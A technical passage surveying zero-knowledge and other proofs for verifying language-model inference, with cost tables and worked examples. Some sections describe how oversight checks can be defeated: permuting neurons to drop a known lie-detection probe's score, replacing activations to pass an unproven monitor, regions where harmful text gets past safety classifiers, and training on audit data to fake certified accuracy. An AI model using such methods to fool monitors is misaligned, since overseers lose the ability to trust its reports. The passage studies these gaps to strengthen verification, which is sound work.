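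The tolerance also grows as the verifier accepts more kinds of systems as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of graphics processor for Qwen3-30B-A3B, their standard score no longer reliably detected a 10% increase in the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choices are. Running the same model in another software package produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit storage. The researchers left that package out of their main set of honest runs and say users have to decide whether to accept such differences.

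## What does each method cost in 2026?

A verifier who has the weights can check a long request cheaply by rerunning it. Solberg's software runs about 4,100 tokens through the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B in 1.3 seconds on one graphics card. The rerun costs about 0.09 cents at the public rental price he quotes, $2.50 an hour. A Sable proof of the same request takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents, about 70 times as much, but the verifier needs neither the weights nor a graphics card.

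### Published figures

Two systems from 2026 show how much work it takes to prove a run of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters (weights). *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves runs of AI agents, in which a language model also calls outside tools. It proves every model step in one pass over the finished transcript and uses additional proofs for the tools' answers. Proving a 512-token transcript takes about 205 seconds, or 0.40 seconds per token. A real coding-assistant session took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to verify.

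Wang and colleagues say that zkAgent is 767 times faster than zkGPT. That implies about 307 seconds per token for zkGPT, although Qu and colleagues report less than 25 seconds for one GPT-2 inference. A longer text could explain the gap, because a separate proof for each token has to cover all the text before it. Solberg points out that zkGPT's reported time comes without a token count, so nobody can convert it to seconds per token.

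*Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover designed for ordinary devices with little memory. The prover reads its data several times instead of holding everything in memory at once. With two passes, the working memory for a lookup table shrinks to roughly the square root of the table's size, so a table with 4.3 billion entries needs room for only about 65,000. The paper's benchmarks use GPT-2 and a model 500 times smaller.

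The table compares these systems with the ones from earlier sections. Dashes mark values that are missing or not comparable.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Zero-knowledge | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 803 s | 183 kB (for the 7B model) | – | yes | disputed |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | – | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | – | – | yes | one token |
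| DeepProve | GPT-2 | – | – | 0.34 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s | yes | yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | – | – | 0.70 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s | yes | yes |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 | – | 205 s | – | 0.42 s | – | yes |
| Jolt Atlas | GPT-2 | – | ordinary computer | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | no | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | no | yes |
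| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 | H100 GPU | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 21 s per request | yes | yes, but checks one output token by default |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B | – | CPU server with 2 TB of memory | 1,259 s | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 s | no | 5 of 163 chunks |
| Path test | Llama-2-7B | 64 | ordinary computer | milliseconds | 1.7 MB | – | no | one neuron per layer |

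Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve runs at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

These rates can be misleading because they may include tokens that the user wrote. Sable's 4,096 tokens are a long prompt and a 16-token reply, so its 44 tokens a second amount to one reply token about every six seconds. FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens a second also counts all 1,024 tokens of each request. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every reply token instead of one did not measurably change the speed. The prover has to process the whole text either way.

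The times for zkLLM, Sable and FlashProve leave out preparation. zkLLM takes 986 seconds to commit to its model, and FlashProve takes 39 minutes. Sable also needs about 24 minutes to compile its software the first time it runs on a machine.

### Cost per parameter and token

Larger models and longer texts take more work, so Solberg divides each proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For Sable, this gives

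$$\frac{92.5\ \text{s}}{(32.5 \times 10^{9}) \cdot 4{,}096} \approx 0.69 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{s}$$

or about 0.7 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). zkLLM's 803 seconds for 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens come to 30.2 picoseconds. By this measure, Sable is 43 times faster.

Part of the gain comes from newer hardware. Sable's graphics card has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's and runs them at a higher clock speed. If proving time depended only on core count, about a 12-fold gain would remain, and accounting for the faster clock would reduce it further. The estimate is rough because memory speed limits some of Sable's steps more than core count does.

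The two systems also prove different things. zkLLM hides the weights and approximates the non-linear steps, while Sable doesn't hide the weights and fixes exactly how each rounding is done. zkLLM's commitments also require arithmetic with much larger numbers than Sable's, which fit into a single 32-bit machine word. Sable is therefore faster partly because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge.

FlashProve suggests that a proof can be zero-knowledge without taking much time. It takes 0.56 picoseconds per parameter per token, slightly less than Sable. This figure counts only the 16 billion parameters that Llama 4 Maverick uses for each token, out of 400 billion. FlashProve's texts are also short, which reduces the computation needed for attention.

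For mixture-of-experts models, the proving time per parameter depends heavily on whether you count all the parameters or only those used for each token. Sable takes 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token. That is 6.27 picoseconds per token for each parameter used, or 0.68 for each parameter in the model. Solberg explains that however few experts a token uses, the proof still has to commit to all the weights and cover the full attention step.

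### Proving compared with running

Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens in his own software for the integer model, which isn't the fastest way to run Qwen2.5-32B. The proof takes about 90 times as long as running them in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, with 8-bit floating-point weights. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM, a program comparable to SGLang. The two provers therefore have about the same overhead when compared with a well-tuned server.

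A proof's relative overhead looks smaller when the baseline is slow. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's overhead is only 17-fold at 4,096 tokens, mainly because Solberg's software takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token with that model. The same proof takes 41 times as long as processing the prompt alone.

Longer replies also reduce the ratio of proof time to run time. For a request with 3,584 prompt tokens and 512 reply tokens, the proof still takes about 92.5 seconds, because proving time depends almost entirely on the total length. The run takes much longer than before, since the model generates the reply one token at a time. At Sable's measured speed of 37.4 milliseconds per token, it takes about 20 seconds, so the proof takes less than five times as long. But a busy provider runs requests in batches. In a batch of 32 similar requests, each uses about 2.4 seconds of GPU time, and the proof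 again takes nearly 40 times as long as the run.

The provider also has to serve the integer model. For a single request, Solberg's integer version generates 27.5 tokens a second, compared with 25.3 for the 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 requests at once, it reaches 79% of the floating-point speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

### What drives the cost

Matrix multiplications make up most of the work of running a language model, and proving them takes little extra computation. Passing 4,096 tokens through one of Qwen2.5-32B's 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrices takes 107 billion multiplications. Proving the result with sum-check takes on the order of 47 million more operations, because the prover combines rows and columns at random before multiplying them. Benno and colleagues cite an estimate that a proof designed for matrix multiplication adds a fraction of a percent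 to the work of multiplying, while a general-purpose proof makes it many times slower.

The steps between the multiplications take far more computation. Each rounding, softmax share and activation function needs at least one table lookup. For 4,096 tokens, Sable makes 108 billion lookups, or about 26 million per token.

Attention becomes the largest item in long texts. Each token compares itself with every earlier token, once in each of the model's 40 attention heads per layer. In Sable, each of these comparisons requires one committed value and one lookup. For $n$ tokens and 64 layers, their number is

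$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} \cdot 40 \cdot 64$$

This comes to 21 billion lookups for a text of 4,096 tokens, about a fifth of the total, and 344 billion for one of 16,384 tokens, nearly half. One text of 16,384 tokens therefore takes 57% longer to prove than four texts of 4,096 tokens each.

Higher precision also slows proving more for longer sequences. Solberg estimates that storing queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 would recover about a third of the lost accuracy but increase proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and by 68% at 16,384.

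The prover also has to encode and hash every value it commits to. Song's FlashProve-Next replaces a lookup method that needed 2.36 billion extra committed values with one that needs none. Tests of its components are promising, but they don't establish how long proving a whole model would take.

With short texts, most of the proving time is spent on the weights. When Lim and Yong doubled the text length for TinyLlama from 8 to 16 tokens, proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Packing twelve requests into one proof took 181.9 seconds, while twelve separate proofs would take 6.5 times as long.

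Batching also helps Sable, though less. Four texts take 253 seconds, consistent with about 39 seconds of shared work plus 54 seconds per text, and the price per text falls from 6.4 to 4.4 cents. But everyone who checks such a batch needs all the prompts and replies in it, so a provider can't combine different customers' requests.

Memory limits how long the text can be. Sable commits to about 600 billion values for a run of 16,384 tokens, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Its prover therefore handles one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them. It still needs 72 GiB of memory on the graphics card and 175 GiB in the host computer, and a text of 32,768 tokens doesn't fit on its 96-gigabyte card. FlashProve needs an 80-gigabyte card and a host with 260 to 290 gigabytes of memory, depending on the source.

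The size of the field elements also affects how much storage the weights need. Lim and Yong use 32 bytes for each element, so the 70 billion weights of their largest model would take 2.24 terabytes. In Sable's small field, they would take 280 gigabytes. Lim and Yong keep the weights on disk and commit to them in portions, which limited memory use during the commitment to about 387 gigabytes.

### Who pays

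In a full reveal, the verifier has to repeat the computation, and both sides need bandwidth to transfer the data. The trace that Anchuri and colleagues use for Llama-2-7B has about 786,000 values per token. At two bytes per value, the trace of a 4,096-token run would take up 6.4 gigabytes, nearly 50 times the size of Sable's proof for a larger model. Statistical checks such as TOPLOC avoid the transfer, but the verifier still has to run the model. Refereed delegation requires someone to do a second complete run.

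The path test requires very little computation from the prover or the verifier. Anchuri and colleagues report that it cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but with a much weaker guarantee.

In Maverick, the customer's laptop checks the server's matrix multiplications, and the server does no computation beyond running the model. Merbaum and colleagues compare Maverick with FlashProve, which takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. With the same model, a laptop using Maverick generates and checks several tokens a second, but the customer sees every hidden activation.

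The provider pays most of the cost of cryptographic proofs and presumably passes it on to customers. FlashProve's customers download a 6.5-megabyte commitment once and 18.8 megabytes per request. Checking a proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24, so extra cores barely help. Sable's verifier takes 18.8 seconds for the 4,096-token proof, but most of that time is spent in slow Python code, and Solberg estimates that a fully compiled version would take only a few seconds.

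The provider can save money by proving requests in batches. FlashProve proves 24 requests together in 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds of GPU time each, compared with 58.8 seconds for a request on its own. If an H100 cost the same $2.50 an hour as Sable's card, batching would cut the cost of a proof from about 4.1 cents to 0.6 cents, but each customer would wait nearly four minutes instead of one.

### Are proofs of large models still infeasible?

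Anchuri and colleagues write that cryptographic proofs typically take at least 1,000 times as long as the computation itself, and that full proofs of machine-learning models "still appear to be infeasible". They cite zkLLM, which takes 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Benno and colleagues put the overhead of general-purpose proofs at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times.

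The best specialised provers now improve on those figures. Sable and FlashProve are 70 to 95 times slower than well-tuned inference, and each runs on a single graphics card. They cover an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion. The delay for a single request is about one to two minutes for up to 4,096 tokens and 4 to 11 minutes for 16,384, depending on the model. According to Infobae, Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on a model for which FlashProve takes under a minute.

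The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second for another model but has not published its code, as Infobae notes. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable labels its benchmarks alpha results and limits texts to about 16,000 tokens. Sable's code and measurement scripts are public, so its figures are better evidence.

The older claim still holds for some uses. The longest text in the table has 16,384 tokens, far fewer than a 100,000-token document. None of the systems proves a whole run of an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model either. Lim and Yong needed 21 minutes for five of 163 chunks on a server without graphics cards. At that rate, all 163 would take about 11 hours. This estimate is probably too high, because in their tests with TinyLlama, 15% of the chunks took 22% of the time.

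The delay matters less if the provider sends the answer first and the proof later. Lim and Yong simulated such a service with TinyLlama, where proving took 30.6 seconds per request. The provider can also prove only some requests, chosen at random after it has answered. With a 90-fold overhead, proving every request would take about 90 times as much computing power as answering them. Proving one request in a hundred would add about 90% to the provider's computing needs, and proving one in a thousand would add about 9%.

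## Can a claim about hidden activations be proven without showing them?

A zero-knowledge proof of a whole run can also prove claims about the hidden activations. The prover has already committed to the trace and proved that it follows from the weights and the input, so it can add a claim about the trace to the statement being proved. The claim can be about any property a program can compute from the activations, and the verifier learns that it holds without seeing them.

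An auditor could use this to run a probe, a small test for a concept in a model's hidden activations. Researchers might record a model's activations while it answers truthfully and while it lies, then train a probe to tell the two apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the products to get a score. A score above some threshold counts as a detection.

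### A probe on the example network

If the hidden activations are (5, 1) and a probe has weights (1, −2) and a threshold of 2, the score is 1·5 − 2·1 = 3, which is above the threshold. The probe works like one more output neuron, so the prover can use sum-check to prove its score, as with any other weighted sum.

To keep the score secret, the prover commits to $u = \text{score} - 3$ and uses a lookup to show that $u$ is between 0 and, say, 40. Here $u$ is 0. If the score were 1, $u$ would be −2, or 99 modulo 101, which isn't in the table. The verifier learns that the output is 9 and that the score exceeds 2, but not by how much.

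The probe adds very little work. On a layer with 4,096 activations, it takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while running a model with seven billion weights takes about seven billion. Nearly all the work is in proving that the activations are correct.

### How the answers add up

Exact scores give the activations away. Suppose the verifier also asks for the score of a second probe, (1, 1), and learns that it is 6. Then

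$$a_1 - 2a_2 = 3, \qquad a_1 + a_2 = 6$$

and the only solution is (5, 1). In general, exact scores from $d$ linearly independent probes on the same $d$ activations reveal all of them. A verifier who knows the example's output weights needs only one score, because the output supplies the second equation. Each proof is still zero-knowledge, but the statements together give away the secret.

A threshold answer reveals at most one bit. But a verifier who can choose the thresholds can find an exact score by bisection, which takes eight answers if there are 256 possible scores. Determining 4,096 arbitrary 16-bit activations would take at least 65,536 answers.

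The prompt limits which activations can occur. A 50-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens contains at most about 850 bits, so a verifier who knows the weights might, in principle, identify it from a few hundred well-chosen answers. Ten answers could be enough to pick it out of 1,000 suspected prompts. Activations recovered from many runs would also expose secret weights, as they do after a full reveal.

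The prover must therefore limit how many different questions it answers about each run. Even one fixed probe with one fixed threshold can leak up to one bit about the weights per run, or up to a million bits over a million runs.

### Who chooses the probe, and when

A prover who picks the probe after the run can get almost any result. For example, to get a score below 2, the prover can choose the weights (0, 1), which give a score of 1.

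Even if the verifier chooses the probe, the prover can manipulate its score if it learns the probe before committing to the weights. The prover can swap the example's two hidden neurons, along with their output weights. The hidden activations become (1, 5), and the output is still −1·1 + 2·5 = 9. The network behaves identically on every input, but the probe's score drops from 3 to −9.

The prover should therefore commit to the weights first. Someone the verifier trusts then has to choose the concept and the test examples, and fix the probe and threshold before the runs they will be used on. Training a probe requires access to activations, so a verifier who can't see them needs either an auditor with access or a proof that the prover trained the probe by an agreed method. If the weights later change, the prover has to make a new commitment, and the probe may no longer work.

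### ExpProof

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proves a different kind of statement about a secret model, an explanation of one of its decisions. In the paper's example, a bank refuses someone a loan. The bank has an incentive to give an explanation the applicant can't contest, and it could use one model for the decision and another for the explanation.

The explanation comes from LIME, a method that runs the original model on many inputs near the applicant's and fits a simple linear model to the predictions. The features with the largest coefficients serve as the explanation. LIME uses only the original model's predictions, but the proof has to cover the computation behind each one.

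A bank that controlled LIME's random choices could keep trying until it got a harmless explanation. To prevent this, the bank commits to one random number, the customer sends another, and their sum determines the nearby inputs. The bank fits the linear model outside the proof, then supplies it with extra numbers that give a lower bound on the loss of any linear model. If the supplied model's loss is close to that bound, the model must be nearly the best fit. The same technique could help prove that someone trained a linear probe correctly.

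Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three standard income and credit datasets. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 hidden neurons each, and their random forests had five or six decision trees. With 300 nearby inputs and a neural network, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kB in size. A variant called BorderLIME, which took 4.85 minutes, first searches for the closest input that gets a different decision. This makes the explanation more informative when the applicant is far from the borderline.

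ExpProof guarantees that the explanation and the decision come from the same committed model. Yadav and colleagues point out that a bank can still train that model to make biased decisions and give innocent-looking explanations.

### Proofs of benchmark results

A prover can also combine many runs into one claim, such as a model's accuracy on a test set. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) did this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* by proving each answer separately and showing that all the proofs use the same committed weights. They demonstrated it on small models, including image classifiers and nanoGPT, a language model that needs a separate proof for each token. A customer can later challenge the provider to prove that an answer came from the weights that passed the benchmark.

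The simplest way to publish such a result is to release every proof along with the model's answers. Others can then use the answers to train an imitation of the model, or to check properties that the provider didn't intend to disclose, such as whether a face recognition model with a good overall score is much less accurate for some groups. South and colleagues describe an additional proof that reveals only the final score, which protects the provider but also prevents outsiders from discovering such differences.

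*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies a similar idea to large language models. The prover commits to the model's weights and shows that a claimed number is the value of a stated objective on public evaluation texts, while keeping the weights and activations secret. A claim about a probe's average score over a set of texts would fit the same form, though the published statement concerns training objectives.

### A monitor outside the proof of the run

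*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) describes an activation monitor that is the closest published system to a proven probe score. The monitor checks whether a language model's answer follows from retrieved documents. It averages the activations for the answer's most informative words and measures their distance from a list of numbers that represents the documents. A matrix in the distance formula gives more weight to directions in which normal answers rarely vary. An answer passes if the distance is below a threshold.

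Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on five models with seven or eight billion parameters. With Llama-3-8B and a set of medical questions, it reached an AUC of 0.942. Rounding the numbers to 16 bits for the proof kept 99.8% of that performance. Yu and colleagues report a proving time of about 12 milliseconds.

That time is surprisingly short. With 4,096 activations, the matrix has 16.8 million entries, all secret inputs to the proof. Yadav and colleagues used the same software library, ezkl, and needed about 70 seconds for standard LIME proofs with only 262,000 rows.

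A more serious problem is that the proof covers only the distance test. Yu and colleagues leave out the model's run because proving it would take too long, and the constraints they describe don't tie the secret activations to any model. A dishonest operator could make the distance zero by replacing the activations with the numbers that represent the documents. The operator could also do this with an all-zero matrix, unless the verifier has some other assurance that the correct matrix was used.

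A complete proof would have to cover both the run and the probe. Wang's NanoZK already commits to the activations between layers in a form that the layer proofs can open internally, so a proof about a probe could use the same commitments. Adding a probe to Sable or FlashProve would also be a small extension in principle, but no published system appears to have proven a probe score together with the full run of a large language model. Peng and colleagues sort 27 studies up to August 2025 into training, testing and inference, with no separate category for claims about internal states.

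### What the score means

Cryptography can prove that a probe scored above 2 on a given run. The claims that the model was lying and that it never lies are separate.

The second depends on what the probe actually measures. In the example network, as long as both hidden sums are positive, the probe's score is

$$(x_1 + 2x_2) - 2(3x_1 - x_2) = -5x_1 + 4x_2$$

so it simply compares the two inputs. Suppose the second input happened to encode the length of a text, and the lies in the training examples were longer than the truths. Someone could train this probe, name it a lie detector and prove its scores correctly, although it detects only long texts.

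One case in LatentAudit shows how uncertain the interpretation can be. The documents said only that researchers had evaluated a therapy in 100 patients, and the model answered that the therapy reduces mortality. The monitor rejected the answer because its distance was 5.9, above the threshold of about 5.4. Yu and colleagues list this as a false alarm, but a reader could reasonably say that the documents don't support the answer. A proof that the distance exceeded the threshold can't resolve that disagreement.

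The monitor's AUC is also weaker evidence about errors that a model makes when it has the right documents, because Yu and colleagues created most of the unsupported answers in the test data by replacing or removing evidence. The monitor can't check whether the documents are true. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an answer faithful to false documents passes, and that the proof doesn't replace testing the monitor.

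Better evidence would come from testing the probe on new kinds of examples and from ablation, which means removing what the probe detects and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing a model's behaviour, proposes that by 2028 developers could include such evidence in their filings under EU law. A 72-hour audit inside protected hardware would produce a certificate with the probe's AUC and the size of the ablation's effect. These measurements would show how well the probe works, which a proof of a single score can't do.

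The same gap exists for guardrails, programs that screen what an AI agent does. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to prove that a particular guardrail ran, but warns developers not to advertise this as proof that the agent is safe.

### Claims about every input

Proving each run separately can't establish how a model behaves on all inputs, but we can prove a claim about all inputs close to a given one. Suppose the example network approves when its output is above 8, and each of the two input values can differ from (1, 2) by up to 0.1. The first hidden sum then lies between 4.7 and 5.3, and the second between 0.6 and 1.4. Combining the worst cases shows that the output is at least 2·4.7 − 1.4 = 8.0, which doesn't quite guarantee approval because the output must be above 8.

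But the two worst cases can't happen together. Both hidden sums stay positive, so the output equals $-x_1 + 5x_2$, which is between 8.4 and 9.6. Every input in the range being checked is therefore approved. CROWN, a verification method, computes such linear bounds through many layers, approximating where a neuron's function isn't a straight line.

In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) use CROWN to prove this kind of claim without revealing the weights. The prover computes the bounds outside the zero-knowledge proof and proves only that they are valid. For networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, a proof takes five minutes to generate and ten seconds to check. They report that earlier private proofs of this kind were limited to networks with about 100 parameters. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input.

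*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) instead covers regions of internal activations in classifiers that detect harmful text. The classifiers were based on models as large as Llama-3.1-8B, and all had regions where harmful content could provably get through. Working with activations avoids listing every possible text, but a region may contain points that no text produces, and harmful texts may fall outside it.

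### Compact proofs

Proving how a model performs across all possible inputs takes either a great deal of computation or an understanding of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on 151 one-layer transformers they had trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to test them all.

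They then used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights carry out its task, to find shorter proofs. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. With this explanation, a proof can cover inputs in groups instead of one by one. For example, one proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, which reduces the number of cases to roughly 64³. The table gives the average accuracy each kind of proof guaranteed.

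| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| tests every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| uses part of the explanation | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| uses more of the explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| the same, without one technique for tightening the bound | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation doesn't account for everything in the weights. When Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention that depends on the numbers' positions to zero, average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%. A proof still has to include that part and cover the worst case, in which all the unexplained pieces combine in the most harmful way. For example, a thousand errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.3 if their signs are random, but they add up to 10 if they all have the same sign.

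Testing every input becomes impractical as inputs get longer. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that testing every input of four numbers takes about a minute, but testing every input of twenty numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. He argues that reasonably short proofs require understanding the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a proof's length and the tightness of its bound can in turn be used to measure how good an explanation is.

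An accuracy guarantee also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model guaranteed to be at least 95.31% accurate could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Gross says the method can give dangerous cases more weight, though the bounds may then be much worse.

A prover could combine these proofs with zero knowledge. Gross and colleagues split each proof into a program that computes a bound from the weights and a general argument that the bound is valid for any weights. Everyone can check the general argument, so the prover would only need to show, in zero knowledge, that the program returned 95.31% for the committed weights. For a large language model, someone would first have to find an explanation that makes the program short enough to run and its bound high enough to be useful.

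## What does an accepted check leave unproven?

An accepted check shows that certain numbers satisfy certain equations. To conclude that a company's advertised model gave this answer to a genuine question, a verifier must also know that the equations correctly describe the model's computation, that the committed model is the advertised one, and that the input was the genuine question. Some of these points are in doubt only with cryptographic proofs, while others remain unproven even if the verifier sees every activation.

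### Equations with a second solution

A proof covers a system of equations, which cryptographers call a circuit. A circuit is under-constrained if it accepts values that no honest run would produce. This happens when a programmer forgets a constraint or makes one too loose.

Suppose the example network's integer model divides its output, 9, by 4 and rounds to the nearest whole number. As in the earlier rounding example, the prover supplies a result $c$ and a remainder $u$, and the circuit should check that

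$$9 + 2 = 4c + u, \qquad 0 \le u < 4$$

With the usual limit on $c$, the only solution is $c = 2$ and $u = 3$. If the programmer saves effort by reusing a table that limits $u$ to values below 8, then $c = 1$ and $u = 7$ also pass, so the prover can choose whether the output is 2 or 1. A bank that approves loans at an output of 2 could then prove either an approval or a refusal for the same applicant.

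Reducing the soundness error doesn't help, because the proof system is working correctly. It shows that some numbers satisfy the equations, and such numbers exist for both outputs. Ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake either, since an honest prover always supplies $c = 2$. For this reason, Lim and Yong ask separately whether the circuit captures the intended model and whether a prover can prove something false about the circuit. Testing that honest traces are accepted doesn't answer either question.

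Circuit designers also have a reason to remove checks, because each one adds proving time. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits from ezkl and zkml, two programs that turn trained networks into circuits. Both build a circuit from standard blocks, and each block includes every check it might need on its own, so neighbouring blocks often duplicate checks. For example, if the next layer already requires a value to be between 0 and 100, a separate check that it is between 0 and 200 is redundant.

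A designer can easily remove too many checks from a circuit. Suppose a circuit requires $x + y = 10$ and checks that $x$ and $y$ are each between 0 and 10. The designer can safely remove either range check, because it follows from the sum and the other check. But removing both lets $x = 50$ and $y = -40$ pass. Xue and colleagues say that under-constrained circuits in deployed systems have already let attackers forge transactions.

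The tool works out what the circuit implies about each value and records which constraints each conclusion relies on. It removes a constraint only if the remaining ones still imply it without circular reasoning. On average, this removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4%. The largest reductions were 48.7% in constraints and 72.8% in proving time. Earlier optimisation tools removed at most 0.4% of the constraints from the same circuits.

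The tool guarantees that the smaller circuit accepts nothing the original would reject, but the original may be wrong. A circuit with the faulty limit of 8 would still have two solutions after the tool shrinks it.

A verifier who recomputes revealed activations avoids this gap by calculating the rounded value directly. Whole-run proofs have the gap, and so do spot-checks that prove each sampled part cryptographically, such as Lim and Yong's. Better proofs can close it, and Solberg tries to do this by proving that every step in Sable has exactly one acceptable result. Someone still has to check that the software implements the equations on paper.

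### Hash functions and secret parameters

A published proof usually relies on the Fiat-Shamir transform, which derives the challenges from a hash. The usual security argument treats the hash function as a random function, but a real one is a fixed public program, and someone can design a circuit around it. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to do this for proofs based on GKR, the protocol that passes claims backwards through a network. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) summarises their result as constructing, for every choice of hash function, a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false statement.

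The construction needs a circuit designed to suit the hash, so the result doesn't by itself provide a forged proof for an ordinary transformer. But the verifier should care who writes the circuit. If the verifier generates it from a published architecture using a public program, the prover can't tailor it to the hash. Sending random challenges live avoids the problem entirely, because the protocol then doesn't use a hash to generate them.

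The first precaution blocks this construction, but other attacks may still exist. Ruling them out would require a security argument, with explicit assumptions, for the non-interactive protocol. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol* limits its claims to live challenges. A plain full reveal doesn't have this gap because it needs no challenges, but a spot-check does if it takes its challenges from a hash.

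Some commitments also depend on a secret that somebody has to destroy. Lim and Yong's prototype uses a commitment from a family known as KZG. During setup, someone picks a secret number $\tau$ and publishes values derived from it. A commitment to a polynomial $f$ then fixes $f(\tau)$ without revealing it. To show that $f(z) = y$, the prover sends a commitment to a second polynomial $q$, and the verifier checks, without seeing the hidden values, that

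$$f(\tau) - y = q(\tau)\,(\tau - z)$$

In the example, the output weights are the coefficients of $f(X) = 2 - X$, and $z = 7$. The correct value is $f(7) = -5$, and the matching $q$ is the constant −1. If $\tau = 10$, both sides of the equation equal −3. A prover who doesn't know $\tau$ can't support a false value, because only the correct $y$ makes $f(X) - y$ divisible by $X - 7$. A prover who knows that $\tau = 10$ can solve the equation for $q(\tau)$. To claim falsely that $f(7) = 0$, it needs $q(\tau) = -8/3$, which is 31 modulo 101, and the verifier accepts.

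Lim and Yong generated their parameters locally with a test routine. They note that such parameters are fine for measuring speed but give no security against whoever ran the routine, because that person may know the secret used to generate them. A real deployment would use parameters from a public ceremony, in which many participants each contribute a secret and a forger would need all of them. Sable and FlashProve avoid the problem by committing with hashes and Merkle trees, which have no such secret.

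### Good results on known test data

A sound proof with an honest setup can still prove a narrower statement than the verifier thinks. For example, suppose an auditor confirms that a network gives 9 on the input (1, 2). For inputs near that point, the example network computes $-x_1 + 5x_2$. A network that computes $x_1 + 4x_2$ also gives 9 on (1, 2), but it gives 6 on (2, 1), where the example network gives 3.

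In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues use this gap to attack certificates of accuracy, fairness and privacy. In their example, an insurer profits from denying claims and knows the audit data before it commits to a model. The insurer builds a training set from the audit cases with their correct labels, then surrounds each one with almost identical cases labelled "deny". A decision tree trained on this set classifies every audit case correctly but denies nearly all other claims.

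The insurer can then carry out every later step honestly, training the tree by the agreed procedure, committing to it, proving its accuracy on the audit data and using the same tree for customers. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and below 30% on fresh cases from the same source. A similar attack produced models that treated men and women almost equally in the audit and almost as unequally as possible afterwards. The attacks also worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data.

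Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't reliably expose the fraud, because the provider can add copies of the audit cases until a standard statistical test shows no significant difference between the two sets. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Two of the six certify fairness between groups, and another certifies that training followed a procedure meant to protect people's privacy. A provider can defeat the privacy scheme by duplicating someone's records, because the procedure adds only enough noise to hide one copy. The other three certify accuracy. Their descriptions don't specify when the provider sees the audit data, but they suggest public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The remaining three of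 the nine resist the attack, though they too prove a property only for the data they cover.

The cryptography in these schemes isn't broken, as Luck and colleagues emphasise. Their repair changes the order of events. The provider commits to the model first, the auditor then draws fresh test cases, and only then does the provider prove its score. For $n$ test cases, the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than $\delta$ with probability at most

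$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

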